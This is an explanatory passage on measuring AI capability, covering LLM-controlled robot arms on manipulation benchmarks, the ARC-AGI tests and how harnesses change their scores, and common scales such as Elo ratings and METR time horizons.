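### Six models on ten tasks

Espinola and colleagues used LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten household-style tasks with several steps each. They ran every model at three levels of reasoning effort, with ten starting positions per task, for 1,800 attempts in total. In each attempt, the model had up to 80 turns and the arm could move for up to 45 seconds.

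GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 44% of attempts at its high setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 43%, which is no real difference over 100 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 33%, and the small model GPT-6 Luna never succeeded. More reasoning usually helped, raising Opus 5.5 from 9% to 33%, though the older Opus 5 did worse at high effort than at medium. Astra's attempts cost about $7 each, or $16 per success, compared with $5 per success for Sol.

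The average hides very large differences between tasks.

| Task | Successes in 180 attempts, all models |
|---|---|
| Cream cheese and butter into a basket | 105 |
| Alphabet soup and tomato sauce into a basket | 99 |
| Alphabet soup and cream cheese into a basket | 90 |
| Turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it | 59 |
| Both moka pots onto the stove | 21 |
| Bowl into a drawer, then close it | 13 |
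| Book into the back of a desk caddy | 12 |
| Mug into the microwave, then close it | 1 |
| Mug onto a plate, pudding to its right | 0 |
| Two mugs onto two particular plates | 0 |

At high effort, Gemini succeeded in all 30 of its attempts at the basket tasks. An object dropped anywhere inside a basket counts, while a plate or a microwave leaves much less room for error. The instruction to put one mug on the left plate and another on the right is hardly more complicated than the instruction about soup and sauce, so misunderstanding the request is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

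Some failures began when a model misread the scene. In 287 attempts, a model reported that it had finished the task when it had not. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, put the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup in the basket, left the alphabet soup on the table and reported that it was done. The harness ended every successful attempt automatically, before the model could report anything, so this count does not measure how often such reports are right in general.

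The control software was also a problem, because on average the hand covered only about 64 to 72% of the distance a model commanded before the next turn. A model could detect the shortfall from the position readings and repeat the command, but that used up turns. The 44% is therefore Astra's score with this harness, and a better harness might raise it.

### The same model in a better harness

*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a harness can matter. Its system succeeded in 83.3% of attempts on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks on which no system in the comparison had task-specific training. The best earlier result was 57.1%, from SenseNova-RoboRSI. Both systems relied on GPT-6 Astra, so the extra 26 points came from the harness around the model.

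Wu and colleagues tuned the settings by changing one at a time on 20 of the tasks, with three runs of each, and keeping whatever worked best. These changes produced the largest gains:

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps for each movement instead of 15 | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort instead of medium | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| Images of 640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126 | 65.0% | 83.3% |
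| Several movements allowed in one reply | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Astra corrects the proposals of a vision-language-action model | 90.0% | 96.7% |

Several forms of human help had no effect or made results worse. The success rate fell from 65% to about 62% when a separate call drew up a plan first, and to 60% when the researchers added 12 written reminders based on earlier failures. Removing the wrist camera cut the success rate to 30%.

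With 60 runs per setting, a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance, and choosing the best setting at every stage tends to inflate the final number. Neither problem matters much for the main result, because even if the 20 tuning tasks stayed at 96.7% in the full test, the other 100 would still average about 81%.

Wu and colleagues also tested their system on a real arm in 20 attempts, without practice or hints for the tasks. It stacked blocks and packed fruit in all ten attempts, arranged flowers in three of five and washed dishes in two of five. That made 15 successes, compared with 7 for the same model in the starting harness. The five failures mostly involved small targets, such as the switch on a tap or the mouth of a vase that the wrist camera could not see properly when tilted.

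Wu and colleagues' 83.3% and Espinola and colleagues' 44% come from different tasks and setups, so they don't measure the same ability. LIBERO-10, which Espinola and colleagues used, includes drawers, a microwave and exact placements. Wu and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting, allowed several movements per reply and added a specialised model's proposals. Their images were also sharper, but this explains only part of the gap. With 320 × 180 images, which have slightly fewer pixels than those in the LIBERO-10 study, Astra still succeeded in 71.7% of runs on the 20 tuning tasks, before the last two improvements. Nobody has run both harnesses on the same tasks, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

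### Knowing where things are

Wu and colleagues then investigated which ability Astra's success depended on. To test whether it had learned how robot arms move, they had it work out the angle of every joint without inverse kinematics, the standard calculation that finds joint angles for a desired hand position. Its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20%. When it had to specify every small step of a movement instead of a target, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 40%. Astra could do both tasks to some extent, but ordinary software did them better.

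The other possibility was that success depended on locating objects. The researchers asked the model to estimate objects' positions and compared its answers with the true positions in the simulator. The average error was 14.1 centimetres at medium reasoning effort and 9.1 at the highest. Sharper images reduced the error by almost the same amount. Both changes had also raised the success rate on the tasks. In failed grasps, the gripper was on average 11 centimetres from the object, which is close to the average errors in the estimates.

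The evidence fits the conclusion that seeing where things are matters more than generating joint movements, but some of it is indirect. More reasoning and sharper images could also help in other ways, such as by making it easier to tell a soup can from a sauce can. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results with joint angles may be partly due to the difficulty of writing long lists of numbers.

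Even with an average error of 9 centimetres, the model can guide the arm to grasp a can that it would miss on a single attempt, because it gets another look after each movement and can correct itself several times. When the researchers moved the hand closer before asking for an estimate, the average error fell to 7.2 centimetres, and the share of estimates within 5 centimetres rose from 28% to 48%.

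This division of labour makes Moravec's observation more specific. An old, reliable calculation turns a hand position into joint angles, so the model doesn't need a skill that animals took hundreds of millions of years to refine. It still needs to see in three dimensions, and it is much worse at that than at understanding the instruction.

### What specialised policies still do better

General models have overtaken specialised ones on some manipulation tasks that neither was trained on. On RoboLab-120, both systems built on Astra did much better than the best robot-specific model, which succeeded in 42.9% of attempts, and π0.5, which succeeded in 28%. A laboratory that wants an arm to do a new tabletop job can now write an instruction instead of recording demonstrations, much as developers of language systems stopped training a separate model for each task.

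The order reverses when a model is trained on demonstrations of the tasks it is tested on. In 2025 Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang reported that a vision-language-action model they had trained this way scored 94.5% on the LIBERO-10 tasks, more than twice Astra's score without any demonstrations. For a job that a robot will repeat thousands of times, such as folding laundry, collecting demonstrations is probably still worth the effort.

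Specialised policies are also much faster. Wu and colleagues' system took more than ten minutes on a typical task, and the objects stayed still while the model reasoned. When the system prepared each movement while the arm was still carrying out the previous one, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, because the model was poor at predicting where the arm would be. Ace has about 20 milliseconds to respond to a ball, and a humanoid leaning over a bed has to keep its balance throughout. Wu and colleagues expect walking, touch and skilled use of fingers to require more than locating objects. In Anthropic's Project Fetch experiments, Claude models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely with a robot dog, even though they did not have to develop the low-level control themselves.

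Combining the two kinds of model works well only under some arrangements. When the specialised model proposed every movement and Astra corrected it, success rose from 90% to 96.7%. When Astra could choose at each step whether to hand over control, the runs took less than half as long, but success fell to 58.3%. Astra handed over most of the movements, including many that the specialised model was bad at. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the general model a record of the specialised model's successes and failures, or an estimate of its confidence, to help it decide when to delegate.

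## The ARC-AGI tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

A robot model trained on demonstrations of a chore can outperform a general model that has never seen it done. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such success is poor evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for. The paper included a set of puzzles to test this, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder tests. On the latest, ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026 and 99.9% in September.

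### How to buy skill

Chollet starts from the fact that a developer can give a system skill at a task by building in knowledge or by supplying data. In pole balancing, for example, an engineer's four-number rule can earn the same score as a network trained through thousands of failures.

With enough data, even a very simple program can look skilled. It could store millions of situations with a response to each, find the one most like the present situation and copy its response. Chollet therefore proposed judging a system by how much it can do relative to what it started with and what it has experienced.

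### The formula

Chollet's paper turns this idea into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as success on a task, and w is how much the evaluator values reaching it.
- The sum Σ runs over the "curricula", the different courses of experience that would bring the system to that level. The probability of each is p.
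- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the training situations reveal.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system had at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant new information it received while learning.

The last three terms depend on program length. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S | Y) the length of the shortest program that does so with Y already available. Then

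GD = H(S | shortest program that does best in training) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | system) − H(S | system and new data)] / H(S), added up over every step of learning

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and a program that handles all the training situations still leaves 400 bits to find. GD is then 0.4. Three systems reach the same level of skill. System A starts with 100 relevant bits and receives 300 more, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. System B also starts with 100, but it repeatedly fails to learn from what it is shown and receives 700 more, counting repeats, so its ratio is 0.5. System C starts with 900 bits built in by programmers and needs only 100 more, so its ratio is 0.4.

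Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program for a task. The result also depends on which tasks the evaluator includes and how much weight each one gets. The formula is also less useful for some purposes than others. For example, an employer who wants invoices processed has no reason to care how many examples the software needed to learn the job.

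### A grid puzzle

The puzzles are a practical substitute for the formula. They are meant to hold prior knowledge (P) equal for everyone by requiring only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and counting. They limit experience (E) by giving only a few examples of each rule.

Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the output exactly, with two attempts and no partial credit. In one puzzle that Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the tests, the outputs add cyan diamonds around red lines. Here is a simplified version, with r for red and c for cyan:

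```
. . . . . . .         . . . c . . .
. . . . . . .         . . c c c . .
. r r r r r .   -->   . r r r r r .
. . . . . . .         . . c c c . .
. . . . . . .         . . . c . . .
```

In the second example, the red line is vertical and seven cells long. The output adds cyan columns of five, three and one cells on each side. The test input has a horizontal red line of nine cells.

The first example fits several rules, including "add two cyan rows above and two below". The second example rules that out, since it has three columns on each side. It also shows the cyan cells go on both sides of the line, whichever way the line runs. A rule that fits both examples is to keep adding cyan lines on each side, each two cells shorter than the last, until no cells are left. For the test input, this gives rows of seven, five, three and one cells above and below the red line.

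### Scores on the first two tests

For years, programs attempted these puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% this way. According to ARC Prize (2024), the competition record rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Much of the improvement came from test-time training, in which a program trains its network further on the examples in each test puzzle before answering.

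In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 the following March. Its puzzles have the same format, but many of their rules involve several steps that depend on one another. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

The table combines figures from Vahdati and colleagues with later scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

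| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 (cost per puzzle) | ARC-AGI-2 (cost per puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 87.5% ($4,500) | |
| November 2025 | Contest winner, NVARC | | 24% ($0.20) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% ($11.64) | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% ($1.88) | 68.8% |
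| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% ($7.17) | 84.6% ($13.62) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | | 91.25% |
| | Average person tested | 77% | 60% |

Contest entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, so the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. The $0.20 figure for 2025 comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, contestants could use much stronger open models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that fit a compressed 176-billion-parameter language model onto four graphics processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another inspected and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard.

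The foundation often gives human performance as 100%, but that figure applies to people as a group. More than 400 people took ARC-AGI-2, and every puzzle was solved by at least one of them, but the average person solved 60%. Opus 4.6 had passed that average by February 2026.

The cost fell from $4,500 to under $12 in a year, but this is less dramatic than it looks. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the fall largely to running fewer attempts in parallel than o3, which had run a great many.

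### Reasoning or practice?

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that developers have probably trained their models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the tests. A developer could ask a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, have a program check the solutions, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, few of the tests' secret puzzles would be unfamiliar to the model.

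The report's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers, with instructions that did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

This is convincing evidence that the training data contained ARC-AGI material, which is common on the web. It doesn't show how much of the score came from practice, since the test puzzles were secret. According to the same report, models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Those models had also learned from plenty of web text, so exposure to it was not enough to do well. But the reasoning models may still have practised on invented puzzles, because developers would do this during the reasoning stage.

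Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 with every kind of method, and concluded that AI systems had a basic weakness in combining rules. Astra has since narrowed the gap between the two tests to 3.5 points. Better reasoning could explain the smaller gap, but so could practice on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which had been public for 18 months by then.

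Two small systems achieved respectable scores without massive prior training. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1, and CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, solved 20 to 34%. By contrast, NVARC used hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

In Chollet's formula, practice puzzles increase E, which lowers the result. Two models that both score 95% on the benchmark could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as he defines it.

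### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this, notice a pattern in the top-left corner, and work out that the goal is to reproduce it. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules.

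The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the final 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder, and most of their rules do not appear in the public games, so practising on the public set is less useful.

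To calibrate the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public at least $115 each for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, usually for up to 20 minutes, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, though many people failed at individual games. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set.

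### How the score counts actions

The score measures how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out how the game works. The human baseline, h, is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If an AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

In an example from the *ARC-AGI-3* report, a person needs 10 actions and the AI system needs 100. The ratio is 0.1, and squaring it gives a score of 0.01, or 1%. Without the square, the system would get 10% for a very inefficient solution. Thinking doesn't lower the score, since only moves that affect the game count. A cap limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the human baseline.

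Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total score. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it took twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those three levels, it would score a quarter of that, or 10%.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Under the scoring rule, a model could make some progress in many games and still score near zero. For example, a system that cleared only the first of five levels in every game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score 0.7% without finishing a single game.

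### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The foundation studied 160 recorded attempts by the next two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common kinds of failure.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and scored zero.

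The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

Models sometimes passed a level with a mistaken theory of how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept to its theory and never recovered.

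Opus 4.7 tended to go wrong by settling quickly on a theory and sticking to it even if it was false, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### The missing memory

Some of this indecision may have come from the harness. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems:

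1. After each action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.
2. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see about 40 grids at most. Some levels take a person around 50 actions, and one action can produce several grids of animation.

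OpenAI's models normally keep their reasoning from one step to the next. They also summarise long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of cutting off the beginning. With both features on, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's figure of 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in the official test. The public games are easier, so the comparison does not show that Sol was better.

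Chollet replied that it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, as long as testers reported them along with the cost, but not harnesses designed for the benchmark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. With Claude models it scored about 99% on the public games, when the best official score was below 8%. Part of the ability therefore came from people who knew what the test required, which supports Chollet's distinction.

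Such help does not always carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game the researchers had not seen, but stayed at 0% on another.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it on 55 non-public games in two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other harness, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

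| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort made almost no difference to the score with the adapter but a large difference without it. Without the adapter, Astra also did better with no private reasoning than with a little. OpenAI's explanation for Sol's low scores may account for this odd result. With private reasoning switched off, a model has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, the model does some of that thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

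But preserved reasoning probably explains only part of the adapter's success. The adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little to preserve. Better handling of long histories must have helped as well.

The adapter also cut the cost of the test from $26,098 in the standard harness to $18,817 for the best run. That is still about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per attempt, plus the bonus for finishing.

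The adapter result is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because the people in the baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a model should be allowed to do the same. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models through an identical interface, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself.

### Fewer actions than people

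Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, which makes it harder to beat. But the testers earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they made, so they had little reason to stop and think before pressing a key. This makes the baseline easier to beat, especially since Astra could reason for any length of time between actions. The result shows that Astra learns from very few interactions, but people who were trying to save moves might have come closer to matching it.

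Astra may have managed with so few because it invented a compact notation for its notes, which covered the position of objects, the effect of each control and the moves still to make. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

In a separate test, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Together, these programs are literally a world model. Opus 4.7 had failed to build such a model from its observations of the paint container. The human testers had no coding tools, so the foundation does not compare this result with theirs.

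### What 99.9% means

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 99.9%. According to a footnote, the company used its own harness settings, which did not specifically target the benchmark. But the announcement's table compares this score with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

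The foundation called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It points out that the test is tightly bounded, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and every game has a definite goal. The real world, it notes, is far more complex and open-ended. The foundation had urged similar caution before Astra's result, writing at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

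OpenAI and the foundation do not really contradict each other, since a model can saturate a test that covers only part of general intelligence. The foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Learning 55 grid games is good evidence for a small part of this range, but no evidence about skills that take months to learn or that involve other people or a physical body.

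The score also leaves out the knowledge a system brings from training, which belongs under P in Chollet's formula, and counts only the experience it gains inside each game. To address this, the designers made the games unlike anything a player would have met before. That works for people, and for a model unless its developer has trained it on thousands of invented games of the same kind. The report acknowledges this risk, which remains even if the games are kept secret.

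### The December results

On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that year's contest results and new scores for the leading models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, but it reached only 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came close to Astra with an adapter, scoring 97.5%, but trailed it by about 20 points without one, at 49.8%.

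In the contest, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for its grand prize. The best ARC-AGI-3 entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% without internet access, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the prize for the best paper. Their harness gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

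The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to measure whether a system can come up with new ideas, which none of the first three tests required.

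## Putting different tasks on one scale

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the best speech recogniser gets 2.3% of words wrong on Switchboard, and Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. These figures have no common unit, so they don't show whether AI has come further in speech or in driving. Researchers have tried several common scales: the years machines took to get from beginner level to that of the best human, the time people need for a task, a single ability score fitted to many benchmarks, and the tests psychologists use on people.

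### From beginner to best human

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, looked for the year machines matched human beginners at each of several tasks and the year they matched the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
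| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are much less solid than they look in the table. Early Go programs had no tournament ratings, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts) takes its starting date from a television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program. Its end date is the year the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley, though Chinook never beat Tinsley in a match. Tinsley withdrew with cancer after six draws.

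The end date for StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, is too early. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) used DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, but that player had apparently finished 13th in the year's championship standings. Ten months later AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players (Fortune, 2019), so some were still better. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could, which Korzekwa thought was mostly correct (*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, 2019). A version limited to human speed would have reached professional level later, so the crossing time depends on whether fast clicking counts as part of the task.

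AI seems to have crossed the human range fastest by far in image classification, but the beginner level there is based on five people from AI Impacts and their friends. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The winning program of 2012 beat the median but not the best of the five. The upper level is based on a single practised annotator with a 5.1% error rate. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead sets beginner level at about twice the human error rate and superhuman level at half of it, which moves the crossing to 2013–2017. Both versions leave out the 14 years or more that machines needed to reach beginner level.

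Even if the dates were exact, the number of years a task took would depend on more than its difficulty. Go programmers of the 1980s had slow computers and little money, while the ImageNet contest began just before deep neural networks became practical. The list also includes only tasks that machines have finished or nearly finished crossing. It leaves out tasks with no crossing time yet, such as making a bed in a stranger's home, which makes the typical crossing look shorter than it is.

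### Elo ratings

Within a single game, ratings give a finer measure than two dates. The Elo system, which chess players use, assigns each player a number so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in a three-game match in May 2017. That October DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Setting E to 0.89 and solving for the difference gives

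R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 363 points

Three games are too few to show that the May version was better than Ke Jie, but Grace pointed out that it didn't have to be. If it could win at least 11% of games against him, it was at most 363 points weaker, and the October version would then be at least his equal. The argument assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that differences add up. This assumption can fail when one player happens to exploit another's particular weakness, but a threshold of 11% leaves a wide margin for error.

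Human chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Under the Elo formula, the beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against the record holder. Computers took about 49 years to cover this range, an average of roughly 42 points a year.

Elo points cannot be compared directly across games. A gap of 363 points means an 89% expected score for the stronger player in any game, but in a game with more luck the better player wins less often, so fewer points separate a beginner from a champion. Tasks without an opponent, such as transcribing a phone call, have no natural Elo rating.

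### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how this works on METR's later set of 228 software tasks:

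1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and 120 minutes give 60. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's value instead.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

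ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time t that satisfies log₂ t = α / β.

Suppose α is 3.6 and β is 0.6, about the average on METR's original tasks. Then log₂ t = 6 and the horizon is 64 minutes. On two-hour tasks the model would succeed about 37% of the time. For an 80% success rate, the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives a horizon of only 13 minutes. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how much failure the user can tolerate.

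The measure ignores how long the model takes, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for 12 hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do half of everything an employee does in a day and a half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people widely share the graph with the suggestion that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, a far broader claim than success on tasks that a program can mark.

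The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Part of that gap may come from clumsy tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures that the creators of one of these benchmarks examined.

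Driving improved much more slowly. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving software was doubling about every 20 months. It used a separate method for driving, and such figures depend on which interventions count. Still, counting rules alone can't easily explain a threefold or greater difference in doubling time.

Human time is useful as a scale only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. This is plausible when a long task consists of many steps, any of which can go wrong. The assumption fails for questions about videos, because a question about an hour-long film may need no more steps than one about a short clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores, it would still answer half the questions correctly on videos more than 1,000 minutes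 long, but that figure has little meaning. METR also tried the price of freelance programming jobs as a measure of difficulty and found that it did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

METR expects real work to be harder for AI than any of these benchmarks, because benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. The benchmarks hardly test the skills of managers and nurses.

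### The estimates of 2026

By 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The lower end is about the same as the estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because there were few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. The estimate still surprised her. In January her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

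Errors in the human times also bias the result. METR (2026) thought that correcting for them might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no change or a reduction as large as 60%.

The choice of tasks matters even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated time horizons on a different set of machine-learning problems and got about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, compared with 4 minutes on METR's tasks. But the horizon doubled every 4.8 months, close to METR's recent trend. The choice of tasks therefore seems to affect the growth rate much less than the horizon itself, at least among programming tasks.

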